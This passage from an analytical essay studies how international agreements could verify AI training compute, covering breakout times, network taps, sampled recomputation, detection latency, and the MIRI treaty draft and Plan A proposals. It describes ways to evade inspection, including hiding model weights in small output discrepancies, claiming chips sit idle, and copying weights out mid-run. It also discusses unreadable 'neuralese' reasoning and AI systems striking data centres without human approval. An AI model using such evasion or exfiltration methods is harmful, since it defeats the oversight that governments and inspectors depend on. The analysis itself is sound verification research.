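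If refitting takes 19 days, a full-speed run at Colossus 2 would finish on day 29, about as soon as a run slowed threefold. A cap that slows training a hundredfold would then add no more delay than one that slows it threefold, unless the operators want to keep the violation secret. Later training and testing would bring the total to 59 days, 16 more than without any limit.

An operator who wanted secrecy would have to accept the slow run, because refitting would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart want security cameras in the halls and inspections at random times, and work on more than a thousand racks would be visible on the first day. A camera can also record someone flipping a single switch, though that is less conspicuous. Other governments would still have to watch the footage and believe it.

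The nearest equivalent in the Iran deal is the stored IR-2m centrifuges.

| | Stored IR-2m centrifuges | Disconnected fast network |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | Installing about six cascades | Reconnecting over a thousand racks |
| Time needed | About three months | Perhaps two to three weeks |
| First sign | Broken seals on the storeroom | Technicians at the racks |
| Breakout time, including this work | Seven to eight months | About two months |

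Iran could also have kept its other centrifuges running while it reinstalled these, and a data centre could start training on the racks it had already reconnected. But the data centre's network is much quicker to restore than the centrifuges. Reinstalling a centrifuge involves balancing a rotor that spins very fast, and a mistake is more likely to destroy the machine than one made while connecting a cable. Inspectors would notice either kind of work almost immediately, but other governments would have about two months to respond to the data centre, compared with seven or eight for the centrifuges.

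Removing the fast switches and cables from the site would lengthen this, especially if the other parties destroyed them or took them abroad. The operator would need replacements, so Scher and Thiergart's plan to monitor the supply of network equipment would matter as much as the cameras. A government with a hidden stock of switches could still refit within weeks, while one without might wait months for a factory to supply them, though there is no public estimate of how many months.

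Operators would resist this for the same reason that Iran kept its IR-2ms. A company under a temporary pause would want to resume training when the pause ended.

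## Checking declared work: how soon a forbidden run would be noticed

By the middle estimate, Colossus 2 could produce a forbidden model in 43 days, or in about two months if its operators first had to reconnect the network. Whether anyone could stop it in that time depends partly on how soon other governments found out. For a declared cluster, detection latency has four parts:

detection latency = recording + sampling + recomputation + confirmation

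To detect a forbidden run, inspectors need a record of what the cluster did. They have to pick out a false part of that record and rerun the work it describes on other machines, and then people have to agree on what a mismatch means. With the designs published so far, the first three steps could take hours. The designs don't specify how to reach agreement, which will probably take the longest.

Scher and Thiergart cite Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* for the idea of repeating a sample of declared work. The 2026 designs add equipment that inspectors could fit to existing data centres.

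### Recording the traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps on every line between a cluster and the outside world. A tap copies the traffic and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each group of data packets. Anyone who has the data can compute the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and can't alter it later without detection, because altered data would no longer match the hashes.

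The inspectors can then pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The operator feeds the data into a sealed group of machines in the same building. If the data is missing or doesn't match the hash, the operator fails the check. If it matches, the machines run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the output with the recorded answer.

The parties have to decide how much traffic each hash covers. With one hash per packet, inspectors would have very little to recompute for each check but an enormous number of hashes to store. One hash a month would take almost no storage, but inspectors would have to recompute a month's work to check it. They would also have nothing to check until the month ended, and Colossus 2 needs less than a month for the whole training run.

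Storing the data is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

### What a random sample catches

Repeating all the work would take a second cluster about as large as the first, so inspectors would check a random sample. If a share p of the recorded computations is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false one is

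P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, and checking a false record always exposes it, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of finding a false record, and 3,000 checks have a 95% chance.

The formula also shows how soon inspectors would catch a violator at a given checking rate. If they check one computation in a thousand, they will on average catch the violator after about a thousand forbidden computations. Suppose each training step takes ten seconds and the operator covers it with one false record. A thousand steps then take just under three hours, and the 3,000 needed for a 95% chance of detection take a little over eight. Colossus 2's ten-day run would have about 85,000 steps, so inspectors would probably catch it in the first few per cent of the run.

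The number of checks matters more than the share of the work they cover. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Inspectors who made 11,000 checks a day would look at only one request in 1.6 million. If they found nothing wrong, they could still be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

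A violator might try to hide by training slowly on a small part of the site. The next table shows how well this would work at Colossus 2 if inspectors made only 100 checks a day and the share of false records equaled the share of chips doing forbidden work.

| Share of the site used | Run time | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 days | 1 | 15 minutes |
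| 10% | 98 days | 29 | 7 hours |
| 1% | 2.7 years | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 27 years | 2,995 | 30 days |

A violator gains nothing by going slowly, because using a tenth as many chips makes the false records ten times harder to find but also makes the run take ten times as long. In every row, inspectors would probably catch the violator before the run was 1% complete.

### Chips that leave no record

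The table's weak point is its assumption that the violator writes false records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how a violator might do this by adding fake internet traffic to a training run so that it looks like a model serving customers. Recomputation would be a good defence, because each fake answer would have to match what the declared model gives, and producing that answer takes computing power.

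A more careful violator would record no work and claim that the chips were idle. The proposed taps are at the edge of the cluster and don't record traffic between the chips inside, so they could miss a training run. They would still make it harder to send the finished model out, but only after the training was done.

To catch this, inspectors would have to account for the chips' time as well as their traffic. A run of Grok 4's size needs 350 million H100-hours, less than 3% of the roughly 13 billion Colossus 2 has in a year. To rule out a single run, inspectors would need to account for more than 97% of the site's chip-hours. At Huawei's Horinger site, the same run would use about half the year's chip-hours and would be much harder to pass off as idle time.

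Commercial data centres normally have gaps larger than 3%. DeepSeek's average server use in early 2025 was 18% below its daily peak. If Colossus 2 had the same proportion of spare chips, those chips could do the run in under two months.

Inspectors could check that an idle chip is really idle by using the memory wipes described earlier or by measuring its power use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate a site's total computing and comparing it with the declared work. The simplest rule might be that operators must switch off spare chips, which a power meter could confirm. None of these methods is likely to be accurate to within 3% at first.

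Accounting for chip-hours is especially important for reinforcement learning, because an existing model could make millions of practice attempts inside the cluster without sending any of them past a tap. If the operator then served the improved model to customers, recomputing its answers with the declared weights would give different results and expose the change. If the operator kept the new model to itself, the missing chip-hours would be the only evidence of the training.

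Seferis and Fist would call a monitoring system "effectively safe" if it forced a violator to take three years or more to complete a frontier run, which they say typically takes about 100 days. To meet that standard at Colossus 2, the accounting would have to be accurate enough to keep hidden use below about 0.9% of the site's capacity. Their method depends on cloud companies identifying their customers and reporting large jobs to a regulator. That may work well within one country, but it wouldn't help much if the company and its government were breaking the agreement together.

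### Repeating the computation

Recomputation works best if a second machine gets exactly the same answer as the first, which AI chips don't guarantee. They round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Occasionally this changes a word in the answer, and every later word may then change too.

Cankaya thinks operators can solve this by recording the conditions of each computation. Inspectors would need the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the operator split the model between chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation for a model with 4 billion weights, using a program that imitates the original chip's rounding. The program is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

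If the match isn't exact, inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even a good checking method would leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, hidden in ordinary answers to customers. This is a worst case in which the operator controls all the answers.

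The recomputation itself shouldn't take long, because it only has to run the model again. It should be faster than a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that confirms a computation without revealing the data. One such proof took about 13 minutes on one chip for a model with 13 billion weights. By Cankaya's scaling, a proof for a model 100 times as large would take a little over two hours.

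### From a mismatch to an accusation

A mismatch could be evidence of a forbidden run, but a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software could also cause it. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A violator can explain away what inspectors find if other governments accept every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every error as cheating.

Innocent faults are common at this scale. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on failures during Meta's training of Llama 3, that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Most would not appear in a small random sample, but an operator could readily cite them to explain missing data.

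The checks can also raise false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues cite an experiment in which the detection method had a false-positive rate of one in 10,000. If a whole check had the same rate, inspectors would get about one false alarm a day if they made 11,000 checks a day, or one every 100 days if they made 100.

Random errors like these should be easy to tell apart from a large violation. If a tenth of the site were used for a forbidden run hidden by false records, about ten of each day's 100 checks would fail, compared with one false alarm every three months. A few days of results would convince most engineers that something was wrong.

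If a tenth of the checks failed, inspectors might not be able to tell whether the cause was deliberate. A faulty software update could have the same effect, and a cheating operator would probably blame one. Inspectors would have to ask for the update, test it, and examine more of the records. The operator might object that this revealed trade secrets. Critics of the Iran deal expected months of argument over similarly ambiguous evidence.

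Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, that ends in a finding of either error or cheating. That would help, but he doesn't specify the steps or how long they should take, so the confirmation times in the next table are assumed. The table's other figures are also illustrative, but they are based on the calculations above.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
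|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Seconds | 1 day | 7 days |
| Sampling | 15 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| Recomputation | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Confirmation | 2 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Total | 2 days | 15 days | 71 days |

Confirmation takes at least 84% of the total in each column. Doubling the number of checks would save a few hours in the middle case, while agreeing on a confirmation procedure that took one week instead of two would save seven days. The table applies only if the checks reveal the violation. If inspectors have to wait for missing chip-hours to add up, detection could take much longer.

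An open breakout would be much easier to detect. If the operator cut the taps, the hashes would stop arriving and the inspectors would know almost at once. Other governments would then have nearly the whole breakout time to respond, as they would if Iran expelled its inspectors.

### How early is early enough

The next table shows the longest detection latency an agreement could allow, found by subtracting three possible response times from the breakout times calculated earlier. "Too late" means the response would take longer than the breakout even if other governments had proof on the first day.

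| Forbidden run | Breakout time | 7-day response | 30-day response | 90-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, run slowed 34 times | 365 days | 358 days | 335 days | 275 days |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 178 days | 171 days | 148 days | 88 days |
| Colossus 2, slow estimate | 99 days | 92 days | 69 days | 9 days |
| Colossus 2, middle estimate | 43 days | 36 days | 13 days | Too late |
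| Colossus 2, fast estimate | 20 days | 13 days | Too late | Too late |
| Colossus 2, to the end of the main run | 13 days | 6 days | Too late | Too late |
| Colossus 2, one day of extra training for an existing model | 4 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The first five rows include later training and testing, and the last two leave them out. All include the time to switch the cluster over. If switching is legal, the violation starts only when training does, so inspectors would have up to three fewer days in the middle case.

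When breakout takes several months, detection can be fairly slow. For a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the middle latency of 15 days is short enough at any of the three response times, and even 71 days would be short enough. At Colossus 2, 15 days is short enough if other governments respond within a week, but two days too long if they need 30 days. The IAEA's one-month goal for detecting missing weapons-grade uranium would be short enough there only with the one-week response.

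The row for the end of the main run may matter most for a very large site. By day 13, the violator would have a set of trained weights. It could copy them to a disk and finish the work at a secret site with far fewer chips, so stopping Colossus 2 on day 40 might achieve little. To prevent this, inspectors would need proof by day 6, and governments would have to act within a week. The fast estimate of latency meets the day-6 deadline, but the middle one doesn't.

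A one-week response is hard to imagine unless the governments have already agreed on what to do, such as destroying the violator's chips. Even a week would be too slow if the violator needed only a few days of extra training. An agreement would have to prevent such training physically or rely on the threat of punishment afterwards. Stored hashes would help with punishment, since inspectors could recheck old records with better software, but this would come too late to stop the run.

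### Secrets and untrusted equipment

Operators object that inspection could expose their models and their customers' conversations. The taps are designed to prevent this by sending out only hashes. A splitter in the cable also gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can check that it contains only hashes.

Hashes of very short messages are not safe, however. If each hash covered a single token, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look up the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip working for a month could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. Putting 100 packets into each hash would solve the problem, because there would be far too many possible messages to try.

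The sealed machines that repeat the work are a greater risk. Some would belong to the inspectors, and all would handle the operator's weights and customer data. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from there could matter, but he answers that the sealed area might need only three racks, so guards could watch it far more closely than a whole data centre. An inspector's machine could still send one bit through a deliberate failure, so the parties would also need a limit on failures. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem entirely if they needed little enough computation, since the inspectors wouldn't need machines there.

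Each side also has reason to distrust the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing traces of chemicals in the silicon, and that the change is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that two rival governments would both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

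The 2026 designs therefore avoid the need for a chip that everyone trusts by having the operator, the inspectors and a third party each bring their own machine to the sealed area. A result would come out only if all three machines produced the same one. The machines would share only simple optical parts, such as splitters made by fusing glass fibres, which both sides could examine under a microscope. This is a good answer to the fear of sabotaged chips, but if the results differ, somebody has to find out why, which adds to the longest part of the latency.

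The design also depends on data leaving the building only through the taps. Data can also leave by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks it is unrealistic to block such signals completely but achievable to keep them below a kilobit a second. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. An employee could carry the same model out on a disk in a few minutes, so guards at the doors matter at least as much as the electronics.

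### How much of this exists

Most of the equipment is still at the design or prototype stage. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their tap in software at about 39 megabits a second. A typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that do part of the job at that speed, and Cankaya's team thinks a small group of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. People would then need to test it by trying to defeat it.

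Published assessments mostly agree that the technical methods aren't ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of approaches needed years of research. They thought engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor added to existing chips, in under two years. They also pointed out that wider access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expected that, without substantial progress, both the features built into chips and the external devices could be evaded, but they found a plausible way to deal with every technical problem they identified.

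According to Cankaya and colleagues, Harack and colleagues also proposed in 2025 that a cluster's traffic be recorded, using what they call "digital perimeters". Several research groups therefore support the idea, but this does not mean a working system exists.

The most detailed account of progress comes from Amodo Design, which graded the engineering work needed for network taps and recomputation in a US-Chinese slowdown. *Fides*, an open-source software project that tests some of these methods, summarises the grades. The summary gives a total of 17 tasks, but its categories add up to 18: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. If one of those counts is too high by one, at least 12 of the 17 tasks were either not started or not on track.

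The grades for individual tasks are more useful than the total. Work on recomputation methods was active, but work on securing the machines that would do the recomputing and on the system for reporting results was not on track. Engineers had not started on new kinds of taps or on software that gives exactly repeatable answers. The methods for checking are therefore further along than the equipment, which would have to withstand attack by a hostile government.

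*Fides* shows the same imbalance on a small scale. Its demonstration hides one training step in each batch of customer work, and the checks have about a 46% chance of catching the step in any one batch. The chance of catching at least one step within ten batches is over 99.7%, and in one run the checks first caught one in the third batch. However, the demonstration simulates the computer activity, so it tests the sampling but not the taps.

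*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that May, describes a prototype that deals with unrepeatable answers. It also says that many of the approaches discussed were not yet ready to deploy at scale. An agreement signed in 2026 would have had to rely mainly on on-site inspectors and people willing to talk.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying the methods closest to ready, because they need little new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The study covers violations that use thousands of chips for several months, which gives someone time to come forward. A ten-day run at Colossus 2 would leave much less time. The preparations would take longer than the run, however, and an engineer who reported them could warn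 other governments before training began.

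## Two proposed AI agreements and the breakout times they would leave

No government has signed an agreement to stop training stronger AI models, but two nonprofit groups have published proposals detailed enough to calculate a breakout time from. Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban all large training runs. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In that plan, the United States and China keep building data centres under joint inspection, and each country can destroy the other's data centres.

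### Sixteen chips and 2,000 years

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

A violator with one exempt cluster would get nowhere near the frontier. By the earlier formula, a run of Grok 4's size on 16 chips at 50% utilisation would take

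5×10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25×10^10 seconds, or about 2,000 years

The same 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the exemption is small enough even for the draft's much lower limit. But a violator could own many exempt clusters. A hundred of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks if they worked together as efficiently as the chips in a single cluster. To complete a training run of Grok 4's size within a year, the violator would need nearly 2,000 clusters, or about 32,000 chips.

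Training on scattered chips is still hard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. But if the frontier means Grok 4's run, 0.1% of it is 5×10^23 FLOP, which is half the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft. Runs on scattered chips could therefore soon exceed that limit, though they are still far from one set at the frontier.

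MIRI deliberately chose a low limit, explaining in the draft that nobody knows what size of training run would produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The limit is below the compute used to train some models that are already widely used, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24 FLOP).

### If a state seized its monitored clusters

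The 2,000-year figure applies only to chips outside the monitoring. The draft would let people keep using existing AI models, so large data centres would still run under inspection. A government could expel the inspectors and take over these data centres. The table gives the run times for sites described earlier, again at 40% utilisation.

| Chips seized | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of Grok 4's size |
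|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 9 hours | 179 days |
| Colossus 2 | 28 minutes | 10 days |
| Five largest US sites | 9 minutes | 3 days |

Nobody could finish a run in nine minutes, if only because switching the machines over takes longer. The middle column mainly shows that the 10^24 limit gives no protection once a state has seized a large site. The government would also have little use for a model of that size, because it would already have better ones. It would want a model stronger than those that exist, so the smallest sensible measure is a run of Grok 4's size.

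With switching and later training included, breakout would take 43 days at Colossus 2 and about seven months at Horinger. The same treaty would therefore leave the United States with a much shorter breakout time than China, unless China pooled several sites. Even Horinger's seven months is only about as long as Iran would need under zero enrichment and zero stock, and Iran would have to install its machines first.

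An open seizure would be obvious from the first day, so other governments would have nearly all 43 days to respond. MIRI's draft lists sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and, "if needed", disrupting the forbidden project. Judging by Iran, sanctions would take far too long, so only disruption could work in time at Colossus 2. Samore also had force in mind for Iran, but with a year's warning instead of six weeks.

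The draft's ban on research would do more to keep breakout time long than its limit on FLOP. If governments stopped work on better algorithms, Horinger's run would still take 179 days after two years, instead of the 45 in the earlier illustration. But they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban, and a new algorithm is much easier to hide than a building full of chips.

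### Plan A

Plan A is a year-by-year story of what its writers think governments should do. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Both governments want to avoid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and produce successively better AI systems faster than people can follow.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes the deal. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan's text. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies continue to train models there, under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. The companies have to publish their research, and regulators decide which new methods are too dangerous to use.

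The plan is meant to slow AI down, but it lets the number of chips keep growing throughout because the AI Futures Project would rather have progress come from chips than from algorithms. A hidden project can copy a published algorithm, but it would have to get its own data centre. If a country hid 1% of the world's chips in 2030 and the declared stock then grew a hundredfold, the hidden share would fall to about 0.01%.

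Alexander also argues that the deal can't simply stop everything for fifty years, because it would probably collapse first. One of his examples is the Iran nuclear deal, which he says barely lasted two years.

To deter cheating, the plan puts nearly all American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and nearly all Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War nuclear doctrine. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, the arrangement would apply to chips added after the deal. It is meant to make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly where they started.

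### The chips nobody finds

The deal depends on how many chips a country could keep out of it, and accounts of Plan A differ on the number. Alexander says the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. The plan's supplement on secret projects, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% range of 0.1 to 1.4% for the hidden share, assuming a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal and faces competent American policies. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the story, the figure is only about 500,000.

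These figures are closer together than they look. In the story, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the median is about 0.75% of the total, near the middle of the range, and 500,000 is 0.25%. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the range, so it seems to be the cautious end of the estimate. The supplement's range covers only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. One of the plan's authors adds that the median does not account for the chance of finding the project later.

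Alexander reports that a hidden project with 1.5% of the chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion. A rough check can use the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that ten times as many chips make the explosion about five times as fast. The check assumes that half the world's 200 million chips do AI research and that an explosion on that half would take a year. The last column gives the time the same hidden chips would need for a training run of Grok 4's size.

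| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Intelligence explosion | Run of Grok 4's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 77 years | 72 days |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 41 years | 29 days |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 years | 10 days |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 12 years | 5 days |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 12 years | 5 days |

The estimate of a decade holds across the whole range, though the project's own model is more detailed than this. The rule may not work this far outside the conditions it was meant for. The hidden project could also shorten its work by using everything that honest companies published. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that AI chips mostly seem to fail after about five years of use, so a twelve-year project would have to find replacements.

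Breakout time depends heavily on which product is forbidden, as the last column shows. A secret site with 1.5 million chips would need 19 years for an intelligence explosion but ten days for a run of Grok 4's size, if its operators could connect all the chips in one place. If the largest run is 5×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 6×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2029, and the same site would need 33 years to match it. So a hidden project could quickly train a model that was impressive by 2025 standards, but it could not keep up with the declared data centres.

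This comparison is less comforting for MIRI's treaty, which freezes the declared side. Figures in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* imply a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A government that had hidden 0.1 to 1.4% of those would have the equivalent of 22,000 to 310,000 H100s. With those, a training run of Grok 4's size would take between seven weeks and 22 months, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about a day at most. Catching small unreported clusters would be pointless if a stock that size went undetected.

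There is some evidence that more than 1.4% could escape. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's total. The median is about twice the top of Plan A's range.

It isn't a direct test, because the smugglers only had to get past American export controls, not hide the chips from inspectors working inside China with the government's formal consent. And 660,000 would be only about 0.3% of the 200 million chips projected in the story by 2029. Still, the supplement's range assumes that American officials carry out the plan well, and smuggling on this scale is a reason to doubt that they would.

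### From a year to fourteen hours

Growth in declared chips makes hidden projects unimportant, but it also makes a breakout at the declared sites much faster. Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then building huge structures out of dry wood to study the fire.

His arithmetic uses the plan's own numbers. The deal pauses software progress from about 2030, but the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast, so an explosion would be about 25 times (5 × 5) as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 625 times (5^4) as fast in 2040. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and under a day in 2040.

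The table compares these times with two of the earlier estimates of how long it would take to detect a forbidden training run, two days in the fast case and 15 days in the middle case. The last two columns show how much time other governments would have left to respond.

| Deal breaks down in | Chips compared with 2030 | Length of explosion | Left after 2 days | Left after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
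| 2030 | Same | 1 year | 363 days | 350 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 13 days | Too late |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | Too late | Too late |

The 2040 figure is quite sensitive to the growth rate. The plan's supplement projects that the stock will grow by 0.1 to 0.3 powers of ten a year after 2034, and Davidson uses 0.2. At 0.1 the explosion would take about a day and a half, and at 0.3 about five hours. Even a day and a half is shorter than the fastest detection time in the table.

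He adds that a cheating country could immediately use every dangerous method the regulators had banned, since companies would have published them all. It could also copy its models and research out of the data centres as it went, so it would still have a head start in rebuilding if its rival destroyed the chips on the second day.

The best reply to the arithmetic is a reader's comment under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take a fixed time however many chips are available. Suppose a tenth of the original year, about 37 days, goes to such steps. The explosion would then take 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040, and extra chips could never bring it below 37. Detection within two days would leave at least a month to respond.

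The tenth is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real share. The rule of thumb already allows for some delays of this kind, because it assumes that ten times the chips give only five times the speed. But it is a large step to assume that the rule holds across four tenfold increases in a row, so "under a day" looks like a worst case. The estimate of two weeks in 2033 needs only two such increases, so it is harder to dismiss, and a response that took a month would come too late if breakout took two weeks.

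How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. Davidson thinks that if an uncontrolled explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. If the shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

### Whether a government would destroy the chips

Other governments would have only days to respond, which leaves no time for sanctions or a debate at the United Nations, so Plan A relies on destruction. Davidson worries more about whether they would be willing to do it than whether they would be able to.

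In the Cold War, each side refrained from attacking because the other would strike back. He points out that the same logic works against Plan A, because the threat of retaliation discourages the strike that is supposed to enforce the deal. If the United States cheats, China has to either destroy American chips and lose its own in return, or keep its chips and join the race.

Under the plan's figures, the choice is also worse for China than for the United States. In 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing and China 20%. Both would also have some older chips in "cold storage", safe from destruction. These would be divided as they were before the deal, with 80% American and 8% Chinese. Mutual destruction would therefore raise the American advantage from less than 2:1 to 10:1. This makes an American threat to punish Chinese cheating more believable than a Chinese threat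 to punish American cheating.

Destroying data centres wouldn't be enough either, because the cheater could quickly build new ones. Its rival would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and the robots that run them, which together would by then be most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip exports, and expects far more pressure against destroying entire industries. If a president hesitated for a few days, it might already be too late to stop the cheater.

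Another problem is that nobody would know for certain when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar stations can detect incoming missiles and each side knows that the other can detect them. An intelligence explosion gives no such signal, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. The review also raises the concern that a country could use its power for other reasons. China, for example, might decide that its economy could survive without AI chips better than the American one.

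The reviewer's other main complaint is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn while in use. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. The lack of a procedure matters for response time because a government that suspects cheating can only argue or resort to destruction.

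The "continue" messages might offer an option in between. A government could stop sending them for a few days while inspectors looked into an alarm, which should be much easier to decide on than an air strike. This would work only if the chips restarted properly afterwards and the cheater hadn't secretly disabled the mechanism, which Davidson thinks is possible. If most businesses ran on those chips, a pause would also be expensive, so rivals would be tempted to use it as ordinary economic pressure.

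Davidson suggests a more drastic remedy, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but not the false alarms, which could come as often as once a day. The system would therefore have to wait for a pattern of failed checks, and someone would have to decide in advance what pattern justified destroying much of a country's economy.

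### What the authors reply

Davidson raised the problem with the AI Futures Project before publication, in his comments on a draft. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, mutual destruction is a large part of the project's answer.

One of the plan's authors also replied to the critical review, saying that the authors had debated how much structure to give the agreement, thought they had got it about right, and would gladly accept a better system if somebody designed one. The author thought that publishing all research and being able to destroy each other's chips would significantly improve on the present, even if governments had to improvise the rest. This is a fair defence of the plan as better than nothing, but it doesn't address Davidson's main question, whether a president would give the order.

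The review had also cast doubt on whether China would want the deal, since its developers are only about eight months behind and might catch up. The author agreed that this would weaken China's case for joining but thought it would strengthen the United States' case, because whichever side is behind has more reason to want a deal. This also matters for mutual destruction, since a country that joined because it was losing might be less willing to enforce the deal once it had caught up.

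### Holding the hardware fixed

Davidson proposes the reverse, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Breakout time at declared sites would then shrink only as fast as the software improved. He leans towards starting this way because it is easier to change later. If it went badly, governments could allow more chips, whereas persuading anyone to destroy excess chips would be very hard.

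The main drawback is reduced safety. With more chips, developers can use large models that reason in words that people can read. Progress through software might instead lead to "neuralese", in which models reason in internal numbers that nobody can follow. Better software would also leak to hidden projects. Davidson thinks developers could limit this by strengthening security and choosing methods that work well only on very large clusters.

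*Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, treats a version that mainly limits chips as worth developing and says it would be easier to enforce than the published plan. A reader of the original announcement proposed going further by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader estimated that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years. A Plan A author replied that this proposal was plausibly at least as good as Plan A, but worried that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A, could give a country a real advantage if everybody else had none.

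Plan A therefore protects well against breakout at hidden sites and badly against breakout at declared ones, while a hardware freeze does the opposite. The Iran negotiators could lengthen the declared route without making the secret one much easier, because limiting centrifuges at Natanz didn't make a hidden centrifuge more powerful. With AI, however, a small hidden stock of hardware becomes more important as the declared stock shrinks.

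On current evidence the freeze looks safer, mainly because it would leave more time to respond to a violation. Hidden projects might need years, during which spies could find them, while a breakout under Plan A in the 2030s might take days and would succeed if one government hesitated. But this judgement depends on finding nearly all the chips at the start. If 3% or more stayed hidden, the case for outgrowing them would be much stronger.

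### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

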